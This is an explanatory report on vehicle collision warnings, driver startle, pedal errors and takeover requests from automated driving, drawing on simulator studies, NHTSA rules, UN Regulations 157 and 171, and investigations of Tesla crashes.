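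The horn and the accurately timed looming sound made drivers brake 80 to 160 milliseconds sooner than the three other non-looming sounds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.1 to 2.2 metres in that time. Drivers braked sooner still when a looming sound signalled a shorter time to collision than the real one, and later when it signalled a longer time. The drivers went through many trials and were presumably expecting emergencies, so the gain for a surprised driver could be larger or smaller. Still, a looming sound starts quietly and gets louder, so drivers evidently don't need an abrupt blast to respond quickly.

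Spoken warnings take longer to deliver than tones. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites NHTSA design guidelines that recommend a single word or a short phrase with as few syllables as possible, and gives a normal speaking rate of 150 to 160 words a minute. At that rate, one word takes about 0.4 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels more than 5 metres, and a tone pulsing at the rate required by the US standard completes at least two pulses.

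### How early cars actually warn

Lee and colleagues' early and late warnings differ in one assumption, which is how hard the driver will brake. For a stationary car ahead, their algorithm triggers the warning at this distance:

warning distance = speed² ÷ (2 × assumed deceleration) + 1.5 seconds × speed + 2 metres

The 1.5 seconds allows for the driver's reaction and the 2 metres is a safety margin. The early version assumes gentle braking at 0.40 g, and the late version assumes hard braking at 0.75 g. At 50 km/h, the early warning would sound 47 metres away, at a time to collision of 3.4 seconds, and the late one 36 metres away, at 2.6 seconds.

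At the speeds used in the track tests described earlier, all six cars warned later than the early version would have, and four of them (the Jeep, the Mercedes and both Nissans) warned later than even the late version. Lee and colleagues studied a braking car rather than a stationary one, and their simulated car had no AEB, so their collision rates don't apply to these six. But cars now on the road give their drivers less time than the simulator warnings that worked best.

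The US standard does not change this. It sets the sound's pitch (at least 800 Hz), tempo (6 to 12 pulses a second), the share of time the pulses must fill (25% to 95%) and volume, but no minimum time between the warning and the braking. NHTSA wrote in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a reply to carmakers' petitions, that it saw no safety need for a minimum.

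That makes sense if the warning only supplements the brakes, since the car has to avoid the collision on the test track whatever the driver hears. It makes less sense when the driver's foot is on the accelerator, because the driver can cancel the braking before working out what the alarm meant.

### Hearing a warning over the road

A driver has to hear a warning over the noise of the tyres, the wind and the engine. The masked threshold is the level at which a sound becomes just audible over that noise. Noise best hides sounds close to its own pitch, and cabin noise is mostly low-pitched, so a high-pitched tone can be audible even when a meter shows that the cabin noise is louder.

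In Lee and colleagues' simulator, the noise at 55 mph (89 km/h) measured 72 decibels. The quietest warning, at 64.8 decibels, worked about as well as the louder ones. An icon came on with the tone, but the drivers were looking at a display near the mirror, well away from the icon. If they heard the tone, its masked threshold was no higher than about 65 decibels.

This matters because NHTSA changed the reference level in its rule. The original version, of May 2024, required the warning to be 15 to 30 decibels above the masked threshold. Volkswagen asked how to measure that, and whether the listener should have normal or impaired hearing. NHTSA replaced the masked threshold with the average noise level in the cabin, measured over five seconds at 100 km/h beside the right ear of an average-sized male driver. For a cabin like the simulator's, the two versions work out as follows:

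| Version of the rule | Reference level | Quietest permitted warning | Loudest permitted warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked threshold (original) | 65 dB | 80 dB | 95 dB |
| Average cabin noise (current) | 72 dB | 87 dB | 102 dB |

Every 10 decibels multiplies a sound's power by ten, so the extra 7 decibels means about five times the power. NHTSA describes the change as a simplification, but in this cabin it also makes the warning considerably louder. (A quieter car would lower all the figures, and the real threshold depends on the tone and the listener.)

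Lee and colleagues found that warnings don't startle drivers, but all the sounds they played were quieter than the 87-decibel minimum that the US standard currently sets for this cabin on a fast road. They considered about 75 decibels adequate, a level that would fail the standard.

NHTSA has reason to want a wide margin, because drivers play music and open windows. In a road experiment, NHTSA found that both interfered with warnings played at 65 decibels, especially open windows, and that the warnings drivers could still hear often seemed much less urgent. Music and open windows had much less effect on four signals played at 75 decibels. NHTSA repeated and extended the work in three laboratory experiments. Under the standard, however, warnings are measured with the windows closed and the ventilation off, so the margin shrinks when a driver opens a window.

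Muting the music is a gentler way to make a warning stand out than making the warning louder. The US standard requires cars to mute other audio, or bring it within 5 decibels of the cabin noise, by the gap after the warning's first pulse, which comes within a sixth of a second at the required tempo. Carmakers objected that customers might think their stereo had broken. NHTSA checked 15 models from 2016 to 2024 and found that 11 already muted their audio during a collision warning and one turned it down. The 2022 Honda Odyssey, 2023 Nissan Pathfinder and 2022 Subaru Outback appeared to do neither.

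Most warnings last only one or two seconds, and some are shorter, like the one in Paris that only one passenger remembered. A vibrating seat, belt or pedal doesn't have to compete with other sounds. *Dynamic Vibrotactile Signals for Forward Collision Avoidance Warning Systems* argues for vibration on the grounds that some drivers have impaired hearing and others may confuse a warning with background noise. According to *A Comparison of Different Informative Vibrotactile Forward Collision Warnings*, however, sound and vibration warnings typically alert drivers without telling them much about the danger. A short pulse of the brakes suggests the right response, and music can't mask it. But it also pushes the driver's body forward, and may push the foot on the accelerator forward too.

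### What it takes to startle someone

*Performance Recovery Following Startle* (Thackray, 1988) describes the startle reflex as a wave of involuntary muscle contractions that begins with an eyeblink and runs rapidly down to the legs. The reaction starts within a tenth of a second of the sound. A mild reaction lasts about 0.3 seconds and an intense one up to 1.5 seconds. Heart rate and sweating increase much as they do in fear.

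Whether a sound startles someone depends mainly on its volume. According to *What Is the StartReact Effect?* (Carlsen and Maslovat, 2026), sounds of 100 to 104 decibels activate a neck muscle that indicates a full startle in fewer than 20% of trials. At 120 decibels or more, the figure is above 80% in healthy young adults. Most people blink at 100 decibels, but a blink can occur without the rest of the reflex. At least a fifth of healthy people show no measurable response in the neck muscle, so the true rates of startle may be higher.

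Pickett, Harris and colleagues, in *Driver behaviour and fired soil nails*, summarise research on low-flying military aircraft, which found that a fast rise in noise produced more bodily symptoms and more measurable muscle reactions. *A broadband acoustic stimulus is more likely than a pure tone* reports that noise spread over many frequencies also startles people more readily than a single tone.

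Pickett and colleagues were planning to test whether roadside machinery that fires steel nails into embankments would startle passing drivers. They concluded from studies of sonic booms that peaks below 126 decibels were unlikely to produce significant reflexes. That threshold seems too high. The boom studies were based on hand and arm movements, whereas electrodes on the neck detect weaker reactions. Laboratory sounds of 115 and 120 decibels have also disrupted people's performance. In addition, the peak level of a brief bang isn't comparable with the level of a longer burst.

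By these criteria, most collision warnings are unlikely to cause a full startle. The 87-decibel minimum calculated above is far below the levels that reliably cause one, and a pulsing tone is a weaker trigger than a burst of noise. The 102-decibel maximum is in the range where laboratory sounds startle a minority of people. The standard's sound requirements do not limit how abruptly the warning may begin, although Gray's results suggest that a gradual onset need not slow drivers' reactions.

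### How long the effects last

Pilots, like drivers, may have to respond quickly and correctly to an emergency that begins with a bang. Thackray's review for the US Federal Aviation Administration collects laboratory studies of how people perform after a startling sound.

| Task | Sound | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Pistol shot | Average response about 0.95 s, ranging from 0.13 to 3.26 s |
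| Move a control stick and flip a button | 120 dB noise | Average 0.89 s, against 0.37 s for quiet sounds |
| Follow a moving target by hand | 115 dB noise | Worst in the first 5 s, still impaired at 10 s |
| Do continuous subtraction | Startling sound | Impaired for 30 s |
| Match symbols | Startling sound | Impaired for 17 to 31 s |
| Switch to a new task when a radar display fails | 104 dB noise, against 67 dB | Same average delay (2.9 s and 2.8 s), but more errors in the first minute |

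*Studies reviewed by Thackray.*

In the stick experiment, people knew that a sound would come but not that it would be so loud. When the same 120-decibel noise came again after 50 quiet sounds, the average response time fell to 0.42 seconds. The second blast was less startling, which suggests that a driver who has heard the alarm before would recover faster.

Individual reactions also differed widely from the averages. In *Recovery of motor performance following startle* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1969), 30 people did the target-following task. The people most affected made nearly twice as many errors, while the errors of those least affected hardly changed. In the radar experiment, with 15 people in each group, some of those who heard the loud noise seemed dazed and others started the new task at once. The loud noise made the delays much more variable without changing the average delay. One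 person who responded slowly to the pistol shot said, "I thought I pressed it at first, then I realized I hadn't."

Startle requires a strong stimulus, but any unexpected event can cause surprise. In the studies that Thackray reviews, surprise alone lengthened response times by 22% to 35%. In one of them, drivers braked after 0.73 seconds when surprised and 0.54 seconds when alerted. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.6 metres in the extra 0.19 seconds. That is most of the 3 metres that the driver in the earlier example had to spare after reacting in one second to a warning about a stationary car.

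Ziperman and Smith came closest to testing a real startle at the wheel when they set off air bags without warning in front of 51 drivers aged 19 to 74. Each bag went off with a sound like a shot. On average the drivers turned the steering wheel by 72 degrees, which moved the tyres only 3 or 4 degrees, and they kept control of the car. Within 10 seconds they could answer questions lucidly. In the same test, a bonnet flying up startled drivers less but made them turn the wheel further, by 85 degrees. Thackray's account of the test describes how the drivers steered but not how they used the pedals.

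Aviation researchers are more worried about what people do after the reflex has passed. According to a study for EASA, the European aviation safety agency, startle and surprise can lead pilots to drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Training may not help with the first few seconds. In a simulator experiment reported in *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, pilots trained to manage startle responded no better than untrained pilots to an initial disturbance, but did better when a second problem followed. In a car, AEB's intervention is usually over before a second problem arises.

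### From a startle to the accelerator

No researchers appear to have startled drivers with a collision warning and counted how many pressed the wrong pedal. Pickett and colleagues found no published research on how startle affects driving, although their search missed the air bag test.

The closest thing to a direct test is in an appendix by Lee and colleagues, which plots each driver's pedal movements around the moment of the warning. In 278 drives, the warning sounded while the driver was not braking. Ten drivers rapidly released the accelerator during or just after the warning, which is roughly what a designer would want, and two abruptly pressed it.

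Two out of 278 is 0.7%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.6%. Lee and colleagues caution that such movements may have coincided with the warning by chance, and they didn't count similar movements among drivers who received no warning. Only one of these twelve drivers had a collision, and it was minor. Accelerator presses at the sound of a warning of moderate volume are therefore rare, but even a rate of 0.7% would matter across millions of cars.

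The startle reflex may tend to pull the foot away from the pedal. Pickett and colleagues quote an encyclopedia definition of startle as an involuntary bending of the limbs, and bending the hip and knee lifts the foot. The ten releases and two presses are consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that most drivers understood the warning. A seated driver with a heel on the floor could react differently.

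A very loud sound can also release a movement that a person has already prepared. People who are ready to make a known movement on a signal begin it less than 80 milliseconds after a startling sound, faster than a normal voluntary response, and some report that something other than their own will started it. Maslovat, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *Response triggering by an acoustic stimulus increases with stimulus intensity*, found that louder sounds trigger prepared movements more often. Griffith, Akkem and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of a startle-based warning, age, sex, and secondary task*, tried to use a loud sound to speed up evasive steering in automated driving, with 28 people on a moving sled.

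Those 28 people knew which movement to make. A driver about to brake might likewise brake sooner, but a driver about to pull out and overtake is prepared to press the accelerator, and a loud enough alarm could in principle trigger that movement instead. This is the most specific mechanism by which a startle could make a driver press the accelerator. The sound would probably have to be louder than most car warnings, and the effect has not been tested in drivers.

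Age provides some indirect evidence against startle as a common cause of pedal errors. Pickett and colleagues cite a study in which people with an average age of 65 had weaker blink responses to startling sounds than people with an average age of 22, yet older drivers are over-represented in pedal-error crashes. Pedal errors can also happen without a fright, since Schmidt and Young classed most of the pedal-error crashes in the police reports they studied as unhurried.

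Startle research may be more useful for explaining why drivers fail to correct the error. Drivers who expect the car to slow get a powerful surprise when it surges, whatever caused the first press. If people perform worse on mental tasks for 17 to 60 seconds after a fright, as Thackray concludes, the impairment could last through an entire runaway like the one in Paris. However, people in the laboratory made more mistakes on arithmetic and symbol tasks but kept working, which is a much milder failure than holding down the wrong pedal for 20 seconds.

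Drivers respond differently to false automatic braking. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator test of 32 drivers in which a partially automated car braked for no reason. A visual or audible warning alerted 26 of them to the need to act. Four realised it only when they felt the braking, and two never did. Nine drivers didn't move their right foot. In a car with thresholds like Tesla's, such drivers would neither correct the false braking nor cancel braking that was needed.

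Testing whether loud warnings cause more pedal errors would be hard because the errors are so rare. One experiment on ordinary pedal use counted serious errors in 0.2% of pedal applications. If a loud warning doubled that to 0.4%, researchers would need roughly 12,000 surprised drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They could properly surprise each driver only once, since collisions in Lee and colleagues' first experiment fell from 38.3% in the first emergency to 12.5% in the second. Recordings from everyday driving are a more realistic source of data.

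### When drivers stop believing the warning

A warning can also fail because earlier ones were false. In Gray's experiment, one warning in five was a false alarm, and drivers braked needlessly for the car horn more often than for the other sounds. A horn has an obvious meaning, so people respond to it before checking the road. This saves time in a real emergency, but a driver who brakes for a false alarm risks being hit from behind. Drivers responded about as quickly to the looming sound and braked needlessly less often.

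Drivers might instead learn to wait and see. Lee and colleagues suspected that some drivers in their experiment distrusted the warning, because 46 of the 88 emergencies with the least effective responses had included one. But 36 of those 46 warnings were of the late kind, so many of these drivers probably received the warning too late rather than ignoring it. The experiment also included no false alarms, so it can't show how they affect later responses. Lee and colleagues raise that effect as a concern for real cars and recommend research on it.

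The early version of Lee and colleagues' algorithm sounds while a driver who brakes firmly still has time to spare, so an attentive driver who was about to brake anyway will find it a nuisance. This timing prevented the most collisions in the simulator, but a designer who chooses it must accept more of these alarms. Since making the warning louder brought no measurable benefit, Lee and colleagues suggest working on making warnings less annoying instead.

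Some drivers respond to nuisance alarms by switching the system off, where they can. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow an off switch for situations such as racetracks, parades, and carrying a kayak on the roof that overhangs the windscreen and triggers the sensors. Volkswagen supplied data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where UN Regulation 152 permits a switch. Drivers turned AEB off on fewer than 0.005% of 12 million trips, or about 600. In 0.2% of the cars, around 60, it was turned off more than ten times, so a few dozen owners probably account for most of these cases.

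This is good evidence that few European drivers find AEB intolerable. It is weaker evidence about milder annoyance, because the UN rules make the switch awkward to use. Drivers who merely dislike the alarms may put up with them and heed them less. NHTSA rejected the request, arguing that European roads and driving habits differ too much from American ones.

The US ban on off switches therefore leaves an annoyed driver with fewer options. Carmakers may let drivers adjust the collision warning, but it has to meet the standard in every setting, according to the eCFR. A driver who no longer trusts the alarms can still ignore them, or keep a foot on the accelerator when the car begins to brake.

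## Experiments on asking drivers to take back control

A driver who receives a takeover request may have both hands off the wheel and, at Level 3, may be watching a film, whereas a driver who hears a collision warning is usually already controlling the car, often with a foot on the accelerator. To take over, the driver has to notice the request, look up and make sense of the traffic, get hands and feet into place, choose a response and carry it out.

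The right response to a takeover request is also less obvious than the right response to a collision warning. A collision warning concerns one danger, nearly always straight ahead, and braking is a sensible start. A takeover request can mean that the lane markings have ended, a sensor has failed or a crash is blocking the lane. Braking hard because the markings have ended creates a new danger.

### Takeover time and takeover quality

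Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) review 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They adopt the usual thresholds for a deliberate input, which are turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10% of its travel. Smaller movements mostly just steady the car. Some experimenters stop timing earlier, when the driver's hands reach the wheel, so published times aren't always comparable.

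These thresholds do not count pressing the accelerator as a response. If a driver presses it by mistake when asked to take over, timing continues until the driver brakes or steers, so the average includes the mistake as a slow response.

The time budget is how long the car will take, at its present speed, to reach whatever it can't handle. Takeover quality is how well the driver controls the car after taking over. It has no agreed measure, and Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators from the literature, including peak acceleration, lane position, mirror checks and how hard the driver found the task. The indicators can conflict. Braking as hard as possible keeps the time to collision with the obstacle long, which some researchers count as a good takeover, but it is uncomfortable and endangers the car behind.

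### Five seconds or seven

A fast takeover can be bad because the driver may steer before checking the next lane. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a motorway simulator at 120 km/h and gave them an absorbing task on a screen. The researchers told them the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved, revealing a crash in the lane, and a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had 5 seconds to avoid hitting it and half had 7. A separate group drove the same route manually and got no warning.

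| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First deliberate braking, average | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| First deliberate steering, average | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Peak acceleration in any direction, average | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with two more seconds used at least half of the extra time before acting. More of them steered around the crash without braking. Gold and colleagues read this as a sign that these drivers had reached a decision, whereas many who braked did so to give themselves more time. Three drivers in the 5-second group stopped completely and unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

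In both automated groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. This had no consequences because the experimenters had left the middle lane empty. The manual drivers manoeuvred far more gently than the automated groups, even those with less time. The manual groups were tiny, but this difference was still statistically significant, while the difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups was not.

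The drivers in the 5-second group had little time to look around because a car at 120 km/h covers 167 metres in 5 seconds. A driver who first brakes after 2.06 seconds has 98 metres left and must slow at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. If the same driver spends one more second checking the mirrors, the car must slow at 8.6 m/s², close to the limit on a good dry road. With 7 seconds, a driver who first brakes after 3.10 seconds needs only 4.3 m/s², or 5.7 m/s² after another second of looking.

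### What makes drivers slower or faster

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The most useful results come from experiments that changed one thing and held the rest constant:

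| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Some request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |
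| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Within-experiment averages from Zhang and colleagues. Rows marked with an asterisk rest on five or fewer experiments.*

Giving drivers more time to take back control slows their response as much as holding a phone does, but it makes them safer. Drivers take longer when they have time to spare, and a short takeover time may only mean that the situation was frightening. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

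A task on a fixed screen delays drivers much less than a handheld one, which suggests that a good part of the delay comes from putting the device down. Practice shortens response time by a full second, which matters when interpreting the averages because many experiments test each person several times, while a real driver may get the first urgent request after months of uneventful driving.

The benefit of sound and vibration is probably real but may be smaller than 1.41 seconds. In Yoon and colleagues (2019), whose figures Liang and colleagues reprint, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request, 2.23 to a sound, 2.18 to a vibration and 1.88 to a visual signal and vibration together. How much a sound adds must depend on whether the driver would have seen the visual signal anyway. The sound is meant to get a distracted driver to look up, which doesn't require a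 volume that startles people.

In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), also in the review, dense traffic slowed drivers more than talking on the phone did. Younger drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take back control on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Talking on the phone never added more than 0.4 seconds. Older drivers were about as fast as younger ones, and Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age.

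There is less evidence on the quality of takeovers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis covers only time. Of the earlier reviews it summarises, one associates longer time budgets with better takeovers, and another finds that requests combining several signals improve both speed and quality. Traffic can make takeovers worse even when it doesn't delay them. The unchecked lane changes by Gold's drivers could have caused collisions if the lane had been occupied.

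Most of the 129 experiments used simulators, and only 5 used a real car. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. From these, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the pooled figure. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between real cars and simulators, but it may be due as much to the drivers, who were probably trained test drivers watching the road.

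### The slowest drivers

A car that allows only the average takeover time leaves many drivers without enough time. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and Martens and Zhang note that collisions come from that tail. Conditions that raise the average also increase the variation between drivers, and across the pooled experiments the average and the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82.

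Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) examined this spread in take-over times when there was no emergency. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), sometimes while doing a distracting task, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car travels 59 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Distracted drivers took longer, and their times varied more.

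The driver who took 25.7 seconds was not about to crash, so that time shows how long some drivers will take when a request doesn't seem urgent, not how long they need. Some drivers may also respond slowly to a request that the car classifies as urgent, because it doesn't seem urgent to them.

Many experimenters have settled on 7 seconds as a standard budget for a distracted driver, but several of them doubt that it is enough. Liang and colleagues propose abandoning fixed budgets. A car would predict how long this driver needs in this traffic and add a buffer:

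time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

They calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from ten experiments. They also describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows but get worse once it is longer than needed, because drivers become less alert or treat an early request as a false alarm.

There is good evidence for the rising half of that curve but little for the falling half. Nine of the experiments in their table compared two or more budgets. In six of those, the experimenters recommended the longest budget they had tried, so the results can't show when more time starts to hurt. The 6-second buffer has the same weakness, since it partly reflects which budgets people chose to test. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, but older drivers in a study by Yin and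 Pan (2020) preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Predicting how long a driver needs to take back control is also difficult. Cameras and pedal sensors can show where a driver's eyes, hands and feet are, but they measure attention poorly. If a system predicts 3 seconds and the driver needs 9, the error uses up the whole buffer.

### The staged warnings of UN Regulations 157 and 171

Regulators have mostly avoided the problem of predicting takeover time by requiring the car to keep driving while it waits for the driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for roads that have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original version limited the system to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

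UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance. The driver remains responsible throughout, so most of its warnings are for drivers who have stopped supervising.

| | Regulation 157: request to take over | Regulation 171: eyes off the road | Regulation 171: hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the request begins | When the driver looks away | When the driver lets go |
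| First signal | At once: visual, plus sound or vibration | By 5 s: visual, normally plus another signal | By 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road: visual |
| Stronger signal | By 4 s, including one the driver can feel | By 8 s, including sound or vibration | By 15 s, or 20 s, adding sound or vibration |
| Instruction to take control | From the start | By 13 s | No fixed time |
| Car begins to stop | After 10 s at the earliest | By 18 s | By 25 s, or 30 s |

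*The times for Regulation 171 apply above 10 km/h and add up the longest delays permitted at each stage. Manufacturers may skip stages or warn sooner.*

Under Regulation 157, the car also has to check beforehand that somebody is there to respond. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it issues a warning, followed within another 15 seconds by a takeover request. A driver who unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second also gets a request. Once any request begins, the car's own screens must stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving.

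If nobody responds, the car performs what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a halt, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². A car that can change lanes by itself may move to the hard shoulder, while others stop in their own lane. The system then shuts down and stays unavailable until the driver restarts the car. At the 70 mph used in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, a car that began this manoeuvre 10 seconds after the request would stop at about 18 seconds, before their slowest driver took control.

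For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for this sequence to finish before the car gets there. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking to a stop at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least 524 metres, or 14.5 seconds at that speed, before the exit.

An obstacle that appears unexpectedly leaves no such margin. The regulation requires sensors that detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead at that speed, but the car covers that distance in 4.2 seconds, and many drivers would barely have begun to act by then. The car therefore has to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, instead of only asking the driver to take over. A car approved under Regulation 157 is supposed to handle the situation in Gold and colleagues' experiment without the driver's help.

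After a severe fault, however, the car may begin its stop immediately instead of waiting ten seconds, and it may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements.

Regulation 171 permits a long delay before a Level 2 car acts. At 130 km/h, a driver who looks away for 18 seconds travels 650 metres. The regulation's introduction states that driver monitoring can't directly detect whether a driver is mentally engaged. A driver counts as visually engaged again after looking back for long enough to suit the situation, with a minimum of 0.2 seconds. Manufacturers must have a strategy for repeated short glances away, but they decide the details.

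In January 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles endorsed amendments that allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) from ETSC, a European road safety group that considers this risky. Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring rules but worried that such systems would come too close to automated driving, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A further proposal, from April 2026, would let cars withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on roads resembling motorways. Without those requests, checking that the driver is paying attention depends on the camera that monitors the driver's eyes. In the Philadelphia Ford crash, such a camera recorded a driver who was holding up a phone as watching the road.

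### Which inputs count as taking over

The two regulations treat the same movements very differently:

| Driver's action | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171 (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the off control | Ends automation, provided the driver also has control of the steering | Ends assistance at any time |
| Steers | Ends automation if the driver is holding the wheel and exceeds a threshold of force and duration | Overrides the steering; the system may stay active |
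| Brakes harder than the system | Ends automation if the driver is holding the wheel; otherwise slows the car and triggers a takeover request | Overrides speed control, which stays off until the driver resumes it |
| Presses the accelerator | May override speed control, and then ends automation if the driver is holding the wheel; a clear press triggers a takeover request | Overrides speed control if it asks for more acceleration; speed control resumes afterwards |
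| Takes hold of the wheel after a request | Ends automation if the driver is also attentive | Answers a hands-on request; assistance continues |

Regulation 157 protects against accidental takeovers in several ways. The off control must require something like a double press or a long press. A knee against the wheel shouldn't pass the steering threshold, which must vary with whether the driver is attentive, meaning that their eyes or head are directed at the road or mirrors. If the driver's foot slips onto the accelerator while their hands are off the wheel, the system stays on and issues a request for the driver's attention. The press must not make the system break the regulation's other rules, including those on avoiding collisions.

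Two further clauses apply to the accelerator in an emergency. One allows the car to weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The other allows the car to delay handing over control during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. This is close to the opposite of Regulation 152, which requires manufacturers to let the driver interrupt emergency braking. The difference is easier to defend at Level 3, where the car has been driving and the driver may have only just looked up.

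Regulation 171 aims mainly to make overriding easy. It caps the steering force needed to override at 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift a 5 kg bag, and sets no minimum. It protects against accidents through rules on what happens after an override. Pressing the accelerator suspends speed control without ending the assistance, and manufacturers must plan for problems such as the steering cutting out while the driver's hands are off the wheel. While active, the assistance system also may not switch off automatic emergency braking.

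### Cars that warned too late or not at all

A staged warning starts only if the software detects a reason to give one. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its motorway lane in Mountain View, California, and into the paved triangle in front of a concrete divider. There was no longer a car ahead, so the cruise control accelerated the Tesla from 62 mph toward its set speed of 75 mph. The car hit the divider at about 71 mph (114 km/h), and the driver died. No collision warning sounded, automatic emergency braking did not act, and the driver neither braked nor steered away.

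In its 2020 report on the crash, the NTSB blamed limitations in Autopilot's steering, the driver's overreliance on the system, and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It also faulted Tesla's monitoring of drivers. Earlier in the trip, the car had reminded him to hold the wheel, but it didn't do so in the final minutes, and it detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds.

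Regulation 171's limits on hands-off driving would hardly have helped, because the first request could have come as late as one second before impact. Its rules on where the driver looks might have helped if he had been looking at the phone for long enough. Neither would have told him that the car had left its lane, which he needed to know, and the software had not detected a problem.

NHTSA is investigating a related failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The system is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras and then alert the driver. The agency began a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars in October 2024 and opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million in March 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*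 says this stage is often the last before a recall and reports that the system gave no alert until immediately before the crashes. An update to Tesla's detection software would have affected only three of the nine.

A camera blinded by glare and a camera pointed at an empty road can both deliver an image with no cars in it. The software has to recognise that it is missing something, which is harder than recognising a lorry. Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must document the limits that their system can't detect and justify why it is safe despite them.

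NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, describes a possible failure to alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond". Even a clear alert would be inadequate if it came in the last second. The agency is also examining a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the alert for degraded cameras from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to a July 2026 report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, which cites the trade site Electrek. If that is accurate, the change is a reason for concern, because experiments on takeover requests have found that drivers generally respond faster to a signal they can hear or feel. However, nine crashes can't show how often the warnings work.

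### Holding on until the driver is in control

Some systems disengage just as they warn the driver. Regulation 171 allows a version of this at Level 2. When the system detects that it has passed one of its limits, it goes into standby and notifies the driver immediately, though it must end its assistance in a controllable way. In some of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the automation also switched off at the moment it asked the driver to take over.

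On a motorway bend, a sudden withdrawal leaves very little time. Suppose a car is doing 113 km/h around a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, the steering assistance stops, and the wheels straighten at once. The car then drifts outward by the square of the distance travelled divided by twice the radius. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side:

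distance before leaving the lane = √(2 × 1,000 × 0.9) ≈ 42 metres

That takes 1.4 seconds, about half the average takeover time. A real car would straighten more gradually, and a Level 2 driver should have been holding the wheel, but a driver who wasn't holding it would leave the lane before starting to steer.

Continuing to brake can be just as valuable. In Gold and colleagues' simulator experiment, the automation switched off when the driver braked or steered, and the car apparently held 120 km/h until then. Much of the danger arose because the car did not brake when it detected the obstacle. If it had started slowing at 4 m/s² when it issued the request, it would have stopped in 139 metres. The crash was 167 metres away in the 5-second condition, so the car would have stopped in time even if the driver never looked up.

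Delaying the handover also has drawbacks. A car that stops in its lane because its driver is asleep becomes an obstacle for everybody behind it. A car that waits to hand over until the driver is "in control" has to rely on signs that a camera and a few sensors can detect. The Paris driver, who was steering by hand and watching pedestrians, would have shown most of them. Checks on hands and eyes can prevent a handover to an absent or distracted driver, but they can't identify an attentive one who has misunderstood what the car is doing.

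## What cars in everyday use show

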